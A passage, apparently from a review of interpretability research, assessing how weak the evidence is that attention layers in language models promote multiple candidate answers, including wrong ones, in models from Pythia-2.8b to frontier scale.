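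The claim that attention layers promote many candidate answers has the weakest support. Chughtai and colleagues checked it only briefly outside Pythia-2.8b, and Yan and Jia's results for Llama-3-8B and Mistral cover only correct answers. Of the newer studies covered here, only Lu and colleagues scored specific wrong answers, and only one per prompt. None of these newer studies decoded a head's output and compared a full set of wrong answers with unrelated words.

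No published study appears to have made that comparison in a frontier-scale model, with or without mixture-of-experts layers. Li and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to models with more than 100 billion parameters. The nearest evidence from larger models comes from studies of multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, function vectors in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of these studies measures how much attention raises the scores of wrong candidates, such as Spain and Egypt when the answer is Italy.
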